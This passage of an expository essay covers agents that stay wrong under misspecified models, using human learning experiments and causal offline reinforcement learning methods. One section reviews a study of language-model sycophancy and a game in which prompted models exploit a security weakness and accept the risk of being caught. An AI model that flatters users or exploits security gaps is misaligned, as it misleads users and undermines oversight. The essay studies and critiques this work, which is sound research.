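An agent might also suspect that its models are incomplete. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that, for each action a, assigns a probability ξ(a) to a result it can't foresee, and puts a value v\* on such a discovery. Suppose the tribe values tomorrow's payoff at 90% of today's, and performing the ritual forever is worth 90. Skipping it once and then resuming would be worth 81 if nothing unforeseen happened. If the tribe valued a discovery at 100, it would skip the ritual only if it thought the chance of a surprise was above 47%. For the same discovery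 value, this threshold would be higher if the ritual seemed more valuable under the false model.

A change in the available actions can correct a wrong model when doubt doesn't. If a flood kept the tribe from its altar for a single morning, the sun would rise anyway, which would refute the tribe's model. If a contract required the seller to keep output high for long enough, the seller would see the competitor produce less and would keep its own output high after the contract ended. At the 90/10 clinic, a shortage of B would make the greedy agent prescribe A, and it would keep prescribing A after B became available again.

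But the change helps only if the agent has a model that can use the new data. The agent with the fixed gap would also prescribe A during a shortage and see 70% of its patients recover. It would conclude that patients had become healthier and that B would now cure 82%, and it would return to B as soon as it could. The same is true of the central bank if a law forces it to plan zero inflation for some years. If it gave its two models equal weight, it would see that unemployment is 5%, not 5.625%, and stop believing in the lever. A bank certain of the lever would only lower its estimate of c to 5, and it would plan 2% inflation again when the law expired.

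## Do people and language models stay wrong in experiments?

The central bank and the clinic's agent with the fixed gap stay wrong because every model they can consider is wrong. People can drop a wrong model at any time, so we need experiments to find out whether they do. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) reports an experiment in which the participants had all the data they needed.

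A computer picks one of 100 projects, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures, and tests it. The test gives the right result 80% of the time. The participants say how likely the project is to be a success if the test is positive, and how likely if it is negative. After a positive test, the correct answer is

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

and after a negative one it is 0.04. Many people answer 0.80 and 0.20 instead, because they consider only the reliability of the test and forget how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

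The participants did this for 200 rounds. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project succeeded, and a list of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. Their answers had no effect on what they saw, so unlike a greedy or pessimistic agent, a participant who was sure of a wrong answer got the same evidence as everyone else.

Half of the 128 participants, all students in California, knew the two numbers, 15% and 80%. The other half had to learn from the results alone. This is how the average answer after a positive test developed, in per cent:

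| Group | Round 1 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the numbers | 64 | 53 | 54 |
| Did not know them | 60 | 47 | 46 |
| Correct answer | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The informed group closed less than half of its gap to the correct answer, made no further progress in the second hundred rounds, and ended up further from the correct answer than the group that knew less.

The average of 54 doesn't show how the participants split. In the first round, 56% of the informed participants gave exactly the biased pair of answers, and about 5% gave the correct pair. By the last round, about a third were within ten points of the biased pair, and another third were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen. Informed participants who had not started with the biased pair ended up no different, on average, from the uninformed group.

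The evidence against 0.80 was strong. By round 200, a typical participant had seen 59 positive tests, and about 24 of them belonged to successful projects. If 0.80 had been right, about 47 would have.

### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues used more treatments to find out why the informed group learned so little. In one, the computer told participants after the first round that their answers were wrong, but not what the right answers were. Their average answer after a positive test fell to 43 by round 200. Participants who had started with the biased pair did about as well as the rest, so they had been able to learn from the results all along.

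In another treatment, participants could lock in their answers at any point and stop seeing results, but this didn't let them go home earlier. Half of the informed participants saw no more than 20 rounds, which contain about six positive tests, and only 4% saw all 200. Of the uninformed participants, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. Someone who knows the numbers and reasons well needs less data, so locking in early isn't always a sign of stubbornness. The informed participants who hadn't started with the biased pair locked in slightly earlier than those who had, and still ended up close to the uninformed group.

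A third change was a small table that added up the results for the participants and showed the share of successes after each kind of test. The average answer fell to 44 in the informed group and 41 in the uninformed one. But 8% of the informed participants gave the biased pair in both the first and the last round, even though they could see the correct frequencies.

A simple formula separates confidence from inattention. Suppose a person starts with the answer p₀ and holds it as firmly as if it rested on η earlier cases. After n new cases with a success rate of f, of which only a share σ sinks in, the answer is

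(η p₀ + σ n f) / (η + σ n)

Esponda and colleagues estimated η from the treatments with the table, assuming that participants absorb all the information there, and then estimated σ from the original treatments. For positive tests, η = 4.2 and σ = 0.10 in the informed group, and η = 2.2 and σ = 0.18 in the uninformed group. With 59 cases, the formula gives 51 for the informed group and 44 for the uninformed group, both slightly below the actual averages. If the informed group had been as attentive as the uninformed group (σ = 0.18), its answer would have been about 47, which would remove roughly half of the difference between the groups.

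The initial answer therefore counted for only as much as four cases. The clinic's agent needed thousands of patients to outweigh its 500 old records of each treatment. These participants' answers would have fallen to about 43 if they had learned fully from all 59 cases, but they learned as if they had seen six.

Something similar happens outside the laboratory. Esponda and colleagues cite a study by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein of Indonesian seaweed farmers, who kept using a poor pod size despite plenty of evidence about it. The farmers had never looked at their results in a way that would have shown that size mattered.

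Participants who corrected their answers may have adjusted a number without understanding the mistake. To check this, the researchers first showed both groups summarised results until nearly everyone was close to the correct answers. They then gave everyone a new problem, with a 95% success rate and a test that is right 85% of the time. Of the group that had known the numbers all along, 25% neglected the base rate, compared with 47% of the other group. Some had evidently learned the principle, but their average answer after a negative test was 41%, when the correct answer is 77%.

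### A vote that looks like a gamble

The same researchers repeated the comparison with a different mistake and 130 online participants in each treatment. A participant and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 2 wins only if both vote for it, and then pays $10 or nothing, depending on a random number. Otherwise option 1 wins and pays $6. The computer has access to the number and votes for option 2 only when that option would pay $10.

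A vote for option 2 can therefore never pay nothing. It pays $6 in 60% of rounds and $10 in the other 40%, averaging $7.60. Most people instead see a choice between a safe payment and a risky one, and only about a third of those who knew the payments voted for option 2 in the first round.

After 99 rounds, 57% of these participants voted for option 2. So did 75% of participants who didn't know what the payments were or how the computer voted. A third group had full information but read a deliberately convoluted description of the options. These participants had been less sure of their first answer, and 70% of them voted for option 2 by the end. Esponda and colleagues conclude that people tend to keep a mistake when it comes from an understanding of the problem that seems obviously right, and are more open to correction when they know they may have misunderstood.

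This is a problem for an agent with a confounded model, because the clinic's charts contain no sign that there is anything to misunderstand. However, the experiments don't test confounding directly. They show that people can misread or ignore good data, whereas the clinic's agent uses every number correctly and still gets the wrong answer.

### When people's choices limit what they see

In the voting experiment, participants saw what other people had earned from each option in turn. If they had seen only their own earnings, anyone who voted for option 1 would have received $6 every time and learned nothing about option 2.

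In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described a related trap, the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. A person who has a bad first experience with an option avoids it, and so never finds out that the experience was unusual. Like the greedy agent at the 90/10 clinic, people who learn this way can underrate an option permanently but rarely keep overrating one.

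In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) ran an experiment in which people's choices determined the evidence they saw. It tried to separate three reasons for staying wrong: a false initial belief, a trap in which a false belief and the choice it leads to confirm each other, and a biased way of learning from results. First, 86 students in New York took short quizzes on six topics and guessed whether their score on each was low, medium or high. For each topic, they then chose among three gambles 11 times in a row, and saw ten results of the chosen gamble each time. The chance of success depended on the gamble, their actual quiz score, which they didn't know, and a hidden rate that was also low, medium or high. The best gamble was always the one that matched the hidden rate, whatever the student's score.

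Printed tables gave the chance of success for every combination. Galindo chose the numbers so that some false beliefs would fit the results exactly. Take a participant with a middling score who believes it is high, in a task where the hidden rate is medium:

| Gamble | Real chance of success (middling score, medium rate) | Believed chance (high score, low rate) |
|---|---|---|
| For a high rate | 50% | 25% |
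| For a medium rate | 65% | 35% |
| For a low rate | 45% | 45% |

If this participant concludes that the hidden rate is low, the gamble for a low rate looks best, and it succeeds 45% of the time, as the participant expects. The false belief is a decoy in the sense of the greedy theorem, and trying either of the other gambles would show that it is false.

Participants guessed the wrong score category 43% of the time. In the final round, 52% of choices matched the hidden rate, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Galindo counts participants as having learned the rate if at least three of their last four choices matched it, and 38% met this standard. Another 17% were trapped, meaning that at least three of their last four choices fitted a false belief of the kind in the table. Someone choosing at random would make a given gamble at least three times out of four in 11% of cases,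 so a few of these people may not have been trapped. The remaining 45% had neither learned the rate nor fallen into a trap. Participants learned somewhat more often in tasks with a trap than in tasks without one.

Biased learning explained more of the participants' behavior. A person who attributes successes to ability and failures to a low hidden rate will switch to a gamble suited to a lower rate after bad results but won't switch back up after good ones. Participants behaved roughly this way, reacting to a disappointing set of results more than three times as strongly as a simulated Bayesian learner. After better results than usual, the Bayesian learner moved slightly up and the participants slightly down. Galindo also compared each participant's choices with those of four kinds of simulated learner, and the learner with this bias came closest for most participants. A smaller group looked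 more like learners who never doubt their first belief about their score, or who drop it only after strong contrary evidence, and very few looked like the Bayesian.

The pattern was much the same when participants bet on a stranger's quiz score, knowing only the stranger's gender and whether they were American, so vanity, the obvious motive for such a bias, may not explain it. Galindo suggests that people who had underrated the stranger may have overcorrected. This is a guess, and it rests on a weak measure of belief. Galindo inferred participants' beliefs during the task from which of the three tables they opened to enter a choice, because asking directly could have given them an extra reason to learn their score. In the first round, only 69% opened the table that matched the guess they had just made. The size and direction of the surprises also explain only about 4% of the variation in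 how people changed their gambles.

Galindo also describes an experiment by Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) that tests the theory of overconfidence from Heidhues and colleagues more directly. On average, people's choices drifted in the direction the theory predicts but stopped short of the final false belief, largely because many participants learned the truth instead. In both experiments, people could fall into the traps that theorists have described, but most didn't, perhaps because they vary their choices more than a greedy agent does.

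### A theory of flattering chatbots

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy survives training because language models have a wrong model of what people reward. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a looser version of Berk-Nash equilibrium that also covers behaviour that never settles.

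In their theory, a user states something false, and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. The user then approves or doesn't. Let p_S be the real chance of approval after agreeing and p_H the chance after an honest correction. The agent wants approval, but every model it can consider has the form

P(approval | agree) = θ

P(approval | correct) = 1 − θ

It assumes, in other words, that the two chances add up to one, so that whatever makes users like agreement must make them dislike honesty to the same degree. For such an agent, a user who approves of flattery and a user who disapproves of a correction are the same kind of evidence. If it agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting θ is simply the frequency of such evidence:

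θ\* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent prefers to agree when θ\* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 80% of the time, but an agent assumes the two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it gets 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. It would also stick with always correcting, because it would get 80% and infer that agreement would get 20%. If users instead approve of agreement 20% of the time and of corrections 40% of the time, an agent that corrects infers that agreement would get 60% and switches. It then gets 20%, infers that corrections would get 80%, and switches back.

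| Approval of agreeing | Approval of correcting | Agent that assumes the two add up to one | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 20% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Keeps either habit | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if

p_H > 0.5 > p_S

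For an agent that knows both rates, p_H > p_S is enough. This condition holds for half of all possible pairs of rates, while the stricter one holds for a quarter. Rewarding honesty more than flattery may therefore not be enough, since flattery must also fail more often than it succeeds. In the first row of the table, though, the wrong model does no harm, because users do reward agreement.

The greedy agent at the clinic would have escaped its trap if it had known the sum of the two cure rates. Here the agent is trapped because it is just as sure of a false sum.

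The formula also points to a remedy that the paper doesn't pursue. If the agent agrees in half of its conversations and corrects in the other half, θ\* becomes

½ + (p_S − p_H) / 2

which is above one half exactly when p_S is greater than p_H. An agent that tries both equally often will therefore always rank them correctly, however wrong its model is about the rates themselves. With approval rates of 60% and 80%, even an agent that agreed 70% of the time would discover that corrections do better. The sycophantic habit lasts only if the agent agrees more than three quarters of the time.

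The theory starts from the premise that the agent has a wrong world model and does not derive this from how language models work. The paper extends the theory to hallucination by relabelling the two actions as a fluent falsehood and a less polished truth. This leaves the mathematics unchanged and adds no evidence that real systems have that wrong world model.

### The sycophancy game

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues had six language models play the game, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They prompted each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to work out what earned it from the history, which covered the previous ten rounds. In each of 50 rounds, a user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a score of 1 or 0, and the researchers set the chance of a 1 for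 each choice. They tested 100 combinations of these two chances, with ten runs of each, and looked at the final ten rounds of every run.

When corrections usually earned a point and agreement usually didn't, all six models ended up correcting the user almost every time. When the reverse was true, they nearly always agreed. When both usually earned a point, the results varied widely between runs or settings. The models switched most often when both usually failed to earn a point. These results match the four rows of the table.

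It also matches much simpler explanations. A player with no model of users could repeat a choice that earned a point and switch after one that didn't. If both choices succeed 20% of the time, this player switches in 80% of rounds. If both succeed 80% of the time, the player switches in only 20% of rounds and can keep agreeing with the user for long stretches. If corrections succeed 80% of the time and agreement 20%, the player corrects the user in 80% of rounds. The models did better than that in the clear cases, but so would a player who also kept a rough average of the points each choice earned.

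Part of the variation can be explained without learning. Among the settings where both choices usually succeed, agreeing works better in some and correcting in others. An agent that knew every success rate in advance would pick the better choice each time, so its results would also vary widely across these settings.

The paper states that its results definitively rule out "standard equilibrium models", but it compares them with an agent that already knows both rates. The obvious alternative is an agent that has to learn the rates and treats them as separate quantities. If that agent is greedy and its first few flattering answers go well, it will also keep agreeing, and after ten rounds the prompt will no longer contain any corrections to learn from. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a false belief about users from a lack of exploration.

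The clearest result suggests correction rather than entrenchment. Xu and colleagues argue that training leaves language models with a tendency to equate user satisfaction with agreement. If they are right, fewer than 50 rounds of clear feedback were enough to overcome that tendency in all six models tested. But the feedback changed only the models' input, not their weights, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a habit trained into the weights would survive further training.

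### Beliefs by instruction

The second experiment concerns deception. An agent can report honestly for a sure 10 points, or exploit a weakness in a security system, which earns 100 points if it gets away with it and costs 100 if it is caught. Exploiting is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

In the theory, the agent can only believe that the risk of being caught lies within a certain range. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent keeps exploiting however often it is caught, and if the whole range is above 0.45, it never starts. If the range includes values on both sides and the real risk is above 0.45, exploiting can't last, because the agent sees how often it is caught and learns to stop. Honesty can last whether the real risk is high or low. When the risk is low, honesty can last because of the hot stove effect: an agent that never exploits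 can't learn that the risk is low, though most people would welcome the result in this case.

The same six models then played this game under three prompts. The first told the model that it was an optimistic hacker who put the risk of being caught below 10%, and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The second told it to base its estimate of the risk on how often it had been caught, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The third told it that it was a cautious researcher who put the risk above 90%.

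The hackers exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. The cautious researchers almost never did, even when there was no risk. The models with the second prompt fell in between. They exploited less as the real risk rose, but often didn't stop entirely once it passed 0.45.

The experiment shows that a false statement in a prompt can override ten recorded failures in six different models, which matters to anyone who writes such prompts. Xu and colleagues read this as proof that an agent's prior beliefs, and not the real risk, decide whether it is safe. But the prompts specified the beliefs and, in the hacker's case, the refusal to revise them. A model that had correctly inferred from ten failures in a row that the next attempt would fail might still play the stubborn hacker because it was instructed to. The result therefore isn't evidence that the models had formed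 a false belief or that experience had failed to correct it.

Only the second prompt allowed learning, and its results are hard to interpret. After ten rounds of honest reporting, a model has no attempts to exploit left in its history, so it can't calculate the frequency the prompt asks for. It may then try exploiting again because its history no longer includes the earlier bad results. Losing those results works against entrenchment, and an agent with a longer memory might stop exploiting for good.

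The paper's practical advice is to build agents that cannot believe that the risk of deception is low. It calls this "Subjective Model Engineering" and says it is necessary for robust alignment. Its own theorem on sycophancy contradicts the word "necessary", since an agent with the wrong model stays honest whenever p_H > 0.5 > p_S. Built-in pessimism would also work only for the stakes its designers had in mind. An agent that always puts the risk at 50% or more won't exploit for 100 points. For 1,000 points, the threshold would be 990/1,100 = 0.9, and an agent that put the risk at 50% would exploit.

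A better test would measure beliefs separately from choices, as Douglas and colleagues did when they compared their padlock model's predictions with the true probabilities. In the sycophancy game, an experimenter could show a language model ten flattering answers, six of which earned a point, and ask how often corrections would earn one. If the model assumes that the chances of flattery and correction earning a point add up to one, it should answer about 40%. If its answer stayed the same when nine of the ten flattering answers had earned a point, it would not be making that assumption.

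## How can the error be found without trying every action?

The greedy agent at the 90/10 clinic gives everyone B because it expects 55% of patients to recover on B and 54% on A. It therefore expects one fewer recovery if it gives A to 100 patients, but about 70 of them would actually recover. If A's true rate were 54%, the standard error for 100 patients would be five percentage points, so a result of 70% would be more than three standard errors above the agent's estimate. With a true rate of 70%, the chance that 55 or fewer recover, which would leave the agent preferring B, is about one in a thousand.

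The trial patients have to be a random sample. If the doctors picked them, they would pick severe cases, about half would recover, and the trial would seem to confirm the charts. The engineer should also keep the trial results separate from the old records of A. With 500 old records, averaging in 100 trial patients still raises the estimate to 56.7%, above the 55% needed, but with 50,000 it would take over 3,300 trial patients to pass 55%.

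A single early trial loses fewer recoveries than experiments spread thinly over many patients. If the agent gave A to one random patient in fifty, it would need to treat 5,000 people to get its 100 trial patients. The other 4,900 would receive B, and about 735 more of them would have recovered on A. Spreading out the experiments makes more sense once the agent prefers A. Giving B to one patient in fifty then means three fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients, and it would reveal a later change in how the drugs compare.

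### When small trials fail

Linial and colleagues note that exploration can be "costly, risky, slow, or impossible", the last for legal or ethical reasons.

The agent estimates how much harm a trial will do using the same model the trial is meant to test. The drug that looked safe in the charts, for example, is fatal to patients with weak hearts. If one patient in ten has a weak heart, a random trial on 100 patients would kill about ten. Stopping at the first death would limit the harm to one person.

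Delay is another obstacle. If the outcome that matters is five-year survival, a clinic with 1,000 patients a year will give B to almost 5,000 more people before it has the trial's first results, and enrolling more patients won't produce those results sooner.

There can be too many actions to try. Twenty drugs allow over a million combinations, and testing each on 100 patients would take more than 100 million people. Testing many treatments also produces false discoveries. Among 1,000 treatments that are no better than estimated, one or two would still come out at least three standard errors above their estimates by chance.

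A simulator permits almost unlimited exploration, and Linial and colleagues study methods that combine a simulator with recorded data. Their benchmarks include a simulated running robot for which the method's simulator has gravity set to twice the true value, and datasets from which they removed variables that the recorded agent had used. They found that current methods can fail on such tasks. A simulator fitted to the clinic's charts would not help, since it would predict that A cures 54%.

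### What the results on B reveal about A

The agent already has more evidence about A than it uses. When the doctors chose treatments, 64.5% of all patients recovered, compared with 55% now that the agent chooses. If the kind of patients hasn't changed, A must have helped the people the doctors gave it to.

The size of the benefit follows from a short calculation. The doctors gave B to half of the patients, and 75% of those recovered. Let x be the share of the other half, the ones who received A, who would have recovered on B. Giving B to everyone produces the average of the two halves:

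0.55 = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × x

so x = 0.35. On A, 54% of these patients recovered. The doctors' choice of A therefore raised their recovery rate by 19 points, and the agent can work this out without prescribing A once or knowing that severity exists. For any two actions a and b, the formula is

x = [ P(y | do(b)) − P(b) P(y | b) ] / P(a)

The agent still can't tell what A would do for everyone. Let z be the unknown share of the doctors' B patients who would have recovered on A. Then

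P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × z = 0.27 + 0.5z

Since z could be anything from 0 to 1, the rate for A lies between 0.27 and 0.77. (The true z is 0.86, which gives 0.70.) The results on B haven't narrowed this range, but they have narrowed the comparison between A and B, because B's rate could have been anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875 before the agent acted. Given those results, A is the better treatment for everyone if z exceeds 0.56.

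One modest assumption is nearly enough to show that A is better than B overall. 75% of the doctors' B patients recover on B, but only 35% of their A patients would, so the B patients seem to be healthier. If the B patients would also do at least as well on A as the A patients did, then z is at least 0.54 and A's overall recovery rate is between 0.54 and 0.77, a range almost entirely above B's 0.55.

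The calculation also shows that the clinic only needs to test A on patients to whom the doctors would have given B. The charts already contain the recovery rate for patients the doctors would have given A, who would make up half of a random trial. Suppose the doctors first write down what they would prescribe, and the clinic then gives A to 50 randomly chosen patients for whom they wrote B. About 43 would recover. Combined with 500 old records of A, this gives an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of under three points, compared with between four and five for a random trial of A on 100 patients. In 2015, Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl proposed using a decision maker's intended choice as a clue to the hidden variable, in work on bandits with unobserved confounders.

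This assumes that the mix of patients hasn't changed. B's rate would also have fallen if patients had become sicker. A rate outside the range from 0.375 to 0.875 would prove that something had changed, but 0.55 is inside it. The clinic can settle the question by randomly assigning patients to the agent or the doctors for a while, which wouldn't require any doctor to prescribe against their own judgement. With 1,000 patients in each group, the gap of 9.5 percentage points would be more than four standard errors.

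The method is less accurate when the doctors rarely used the other treatment, because dividing by P(a) magnifies every error in the numerator. Errors double at this clinic, and they would grow twentyfold if the doctors gave A to only 5% of patients. With three or more treatments, x is an average over everyone who didn't receive B, so it doesn't show which of the other treatments work better than the charts suggest.

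Researchers have combined records and experiments in several ways. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, cite Sen and colleagues (2017) and Kallus and Zhou (2018) for work on confounded records in bandit problems. Kallus and Zhou narrow the range of possible effects by assuming a limit on how much the recorded decisions depended on the hidden variable. Such a limit would help little at the clinic, where A's range would shrink only to between 0.30 and 0.74 if an expert could vouch that every patient had at least a 10% chance of each treatment. More recent work uses the records to speed up an agent's continued learning. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* describes one such method by Park and Lee (2025), which combines observational and experimental data, and another by Gong and Zhang (2025),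 which uses causal bounds.

### Bounds that direct the trials

A range such as 0.27 to 0.77 is called a causal bound. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, build on a technique that the economist Charles Manski published in 1989. If no reward exceeds b, then

average reward under do(a) ≤ P(a) × (recorded average for a) + P(not a) × b

The second term is calculated as if everyone who received something else would have had the best possible outcome. At the clinic, b is 1, and the upper bounds are 0.77 for A and 0.875 for B.

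An optimistic agent could use these bounds as its starting scores. It would try B first, because B's bound of 0.875 is higher. After B's rate settled at 0.55, the agent would try A, whose score was still 0.77, and would stay with A when its rate settled at 0.70. Unlike the ordinary bonus for scarce data, the causal bound doesn't shrink as charts accumulate.

The same bounds can save the agent a few trials. The upper bound on a treatment's recovery rate is one minus the share of all patients who received it and did not recover. That share can't exceed the share of all patients who did not recover, so every upper bound is at least 0.645, the doctors' overall recovery rate. The agent can therefore rule out an untested treatment only after it has found one with a recovery rate above 0.645. Even then, a treatment that the doctors gave to 1% of patients has an upper bound of at least 0.99. If there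 are thousands of rarely used actions, the bounds rule out almost none of them.

Li and colleagues designed their method for problems with many steps, where the hidden variable affects the next state as well as the reward. They assume a known maximum reward and a fresh hidden variable at each step. Working backwards from the last step, they compute an upper bound on the value of each state s:

V̄(s) = maxₐ { P(a | s) [ r̃(s, a) + average V̄(s′) ] + P(not a | s) [ b + maximum V̄(s′) ] }

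Here r̃(s, a) is the recorded average reward, and the first average is over the next states s′ that followed a in the records. If several datasets cover the same state, the method uses the lowest of the bounds.

The bounds then enter the agent's training through reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. The agent receives

r + V̄(s′) − V̄(s)

for moving from s to s′, so it gains by reaching states with a high bound. Along any path, the added terms cancel except at the ends, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The learner itself is optimistic. It adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, but never values a state above its causal bound.

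In a small example, a robot learns to walk down a hallway and may be steady or unsteady. The correct values are 5.5 for the steady state and 5.0 for the unsteady one. When the values are estimated from the records of a skilled demonstrator, who knew which step size would restore balance, both are 10, so balance seems not to matter. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's records are −42 for steady and −23 for unsteady, so balance seems harmful. The causal bounds computed from the same records are 9.5 for steady and 9.0 for unsteady. Both are far too high, but they differ by the correct amount, 0.5, and this difference guides the robot.

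The main theorem gives an upper limit on the learner's total loss compared with the best policy. For a given gap between good and bad actions, this limit grows with the fifth power of the number of steps per episode for the state-action pairs that the bounds help to exclude, and with the sixth power for the rest. Earlier theory gave the sixth power for the same learner without shaping.

Li and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds with lava, where a hidden wind could blow the agent off course. One demonstrator took a short route past the lava, but moved only when the air was still. Shaping based on the raw records kept leading the agent to that route, where the wind pushed it into the lava. With the causal bounds, the agent quickly learned the safe way round. In an empty grid, the bounds gave no advantage over other kinds of shaping.

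This method directs an agent towards actions worth testing, but the agent must be able to recover from tests that go badly. In the grid world, it could fall into lava and start again. The practical algorithm also skips actions that nobody took in a given state, so its bound for that state can be too low if the best action is one of them.

### Disagreement among hidden worlds

Causal bounds consider every hidden world that could have produced the records. Pace and colleagues sample some of these worlds and measure how much they disagree. They split the variance of an action's estimated value into three parts:

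total variance = aleatoric + epistemic + delphic

The aleatoric part, which comes from chance, and the epistemic part, which comes from limited data, are averages over the worlds. The delphic part is the variance across worlds of the action's average value within each world.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two worlds that fit the 90/10 charts. One is the real clinic, where A cures 70% and B 55%. In the other, the doctors tossed a coin, and A cures 54% and B 75%. The delphic variance is 0.08² = 0.0064 for A and 0.10² = 0.01 for B.

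To apply the idea to real data, Pace and colleagues train a set of neural networks with different architectures and different assumptions about the hidden variable. Each network infers a hidden variable from a patient's whole record and uses it to explain both the doctors' choices and the results. It then estimates what each action would be worth under a policy that can't see the hidden variable. The delphic uncertainty u(s, a) is the variance of these estimates across the networks. During training, the algorithm replaces the target value of each action with

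target value − λ u(s, a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pace and colleagues add this to Conservative Q-Learning.

On the intensive-care records with all 14 variables hidden, the combined method scored 62.2, about three points more than either Conservative Q-Learning alone or imitation of the doctors. With only the patients' age hidden, it scored 66.5, about two points more than either. With nothing hidden, the penalty did not help (67.6 against 68.2). Six clinicians compared the policies' actions on simulated patients without knowing which policy was which, and they also favoured the combined method in confounded settings.

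The gains show that avoiding doubtful actions can produce a better policy from the same records. At the clinic, the penalty's effect depends on which worlds the agent considers. Across the two worlds above, A's value averages 0.62 and B's averages 0.65. A λ above about 8.3 makes the agent choose A, because B's value differs more between the worlds. If the agent spread its belief evenly over the full causal bounds, the two penalties would be equal and B would still score higher.

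Once the agent has acted, the penalty can entrench the error. Suppose the agent still considers the full range of worlds. Its results on B rule out every world in which B doesn't cure 55%, so the delphic uncertainty about B disappears. The remaining worlds still differ about A, so only A keeps its penalty. Pace and colleagues use delphic uncertainty only as a penalty, but it could also be a reason to experiment, because a trial of A would teach the agent a lot when the worlds differ widely about A. An agent that chose trials this way would also have to weigh the possible harm and check whether any result could change its decision.

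The measure's reliability depends on the sample of worlds. If every network learned the explanation with no hidden variable, their predictions would agree and the uncertainty would look small. Pace and colleagues found that a subset of worlds was enough to improve performance in their experiments, but they warn that modelling the worlds can take a lot of computation in large problems.

### Traces of the hidden variable

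Sometimes the charts contain indirect signs of what the doctors saw. Suppose the charts record whether each patient had a fever and whether they came by ambulance. Severe patients are more likely than others to have a fever (80% against 30%) and to come by ambulance (60% against 20%). Among patients of the same severity, the two signs are unrelated, and neither affects recovery or the doctors' choice. The agent knows none of these percentages.

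Comparing patients with the same fever reading isn't enough, because fever is an imperfect sign of severity. This comparison moves the estimates to 0.56 for A and 0.73 for B, so B still looks much better.

The second sign makes a full correction possible. Among the patients on A, those who came by ambulance have a fever in 78.2% of cases and recover in 51.4%. The others have a fever in 70.9% and recover in 57.3%. Each extra percentage point in the fever rate therefore goes with a recovery rate 0.8 points lower. Patients on A have a fever in 75% of cases, compared with 55% in the clinic as a whole. Correcting for the 20-point excess adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 points to A's recorded recovery rate of 54%, which gives the true 70%. The same steps bring B's recorded 75% down to the true 55%.

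In *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2024) extend this reasoning to decisions with many steps. They call such signs negative controls and assume that there is a bridge function, which converts one sign into the value of an action. At the clinic, the bridge function for A assigns 0.34 to a patient with a fever and 1.14 to one without. The second figure isn't a probability, but the average over all patients, 0.55 × 0.34 + 0.45 × 1.14, is the true 0.70.

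In a sequence of decisions, the signs can come from the ordinary record. For a policy that uses only the latest observation, the previous observation serves as the ambulance and the current one as the fever. This works if the recorded decision maker acted on the hidden state itself and the observations are informative enough to distinguish all the hidden states. If the illness had three degrees of severity, a yes-or-no fever reading couldn't separate them.

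For each possible policy, the algorithm finds all the bridge functions that fit the records reasonably well and values the policy by the least favourable of them. It then picks the policy with the highest value. Lu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. As with ordinary pessimism, the records need to cover only the best policy well.

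The correction needs a lot of data. With 500 records of A, the corrected estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 points, nearly as large as the error it is meant to remove. With 50,000 records, the standard error is about 1.5 points. More records therefore help an agent that knows how to use these signs. The algorithm doesn't choose any trials, and it still avoids actions whose corrected value is uncertain. But at a clinic with enough records, it would choose A from the first day.

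A recorded step between the decision and its outcome can serve the same purpose. Suppose the clinic's pharmacy hands out the wrong drug one time in ten, whoever the patient is, and records which drug it gave. Of the 500 patients prescribed B, 50 then received A by accident. Because the mix-ups don't depend on the patient, they work like a small randomised trial. Of those 50 patients, 43 recovered, which gives the missing z of 0.86.

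Zhu and colleagues use this idea to reweight the records before training. They assume that the action affects the outcome only through the recorded step, and that the hidden variable doesn't influence that step directly. If m is the step, the weight of a record with action a and outcome y is

Σ P(y | m, a′) P(a′) / P(y | m, a), summed over all actions a′

which gives more weight to results that are rarer in the records than they would be under the agent's own policy. They prove that, with the correct weights, training on the old data has the same objective as training on the true effects of the actions. On modified versions of a standard task, balancing a pendulum, their correction improved existing offline algorithms.

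In their own medical example, the recorded step is the amount of a drug that a patient actually takes, which may differ from the prescription. The assumption is fragile here. If very ill patients are more likely to skip doses, severity influences the recorded step and the correction fails. Like the method of Lu and colleagues, this one corrects the estimates but does not select further trials.

### Evidence from other places

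Another clinic may already have learned what this one is missing, but its patients or treatments may differ. Suppose one partner hospital records severity and finds that A cures 50% of severe and 90% of mild patients, as it does at the clinic. But 80% of its patients are severe, so giving A to everyone there would cure only 58%. A second hospital has the clinic's equal mix of severe and mild patients, but uses a weaker version of A. Neither hospital's overall result applies to the clinic. Together, they supply what it needs:

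0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

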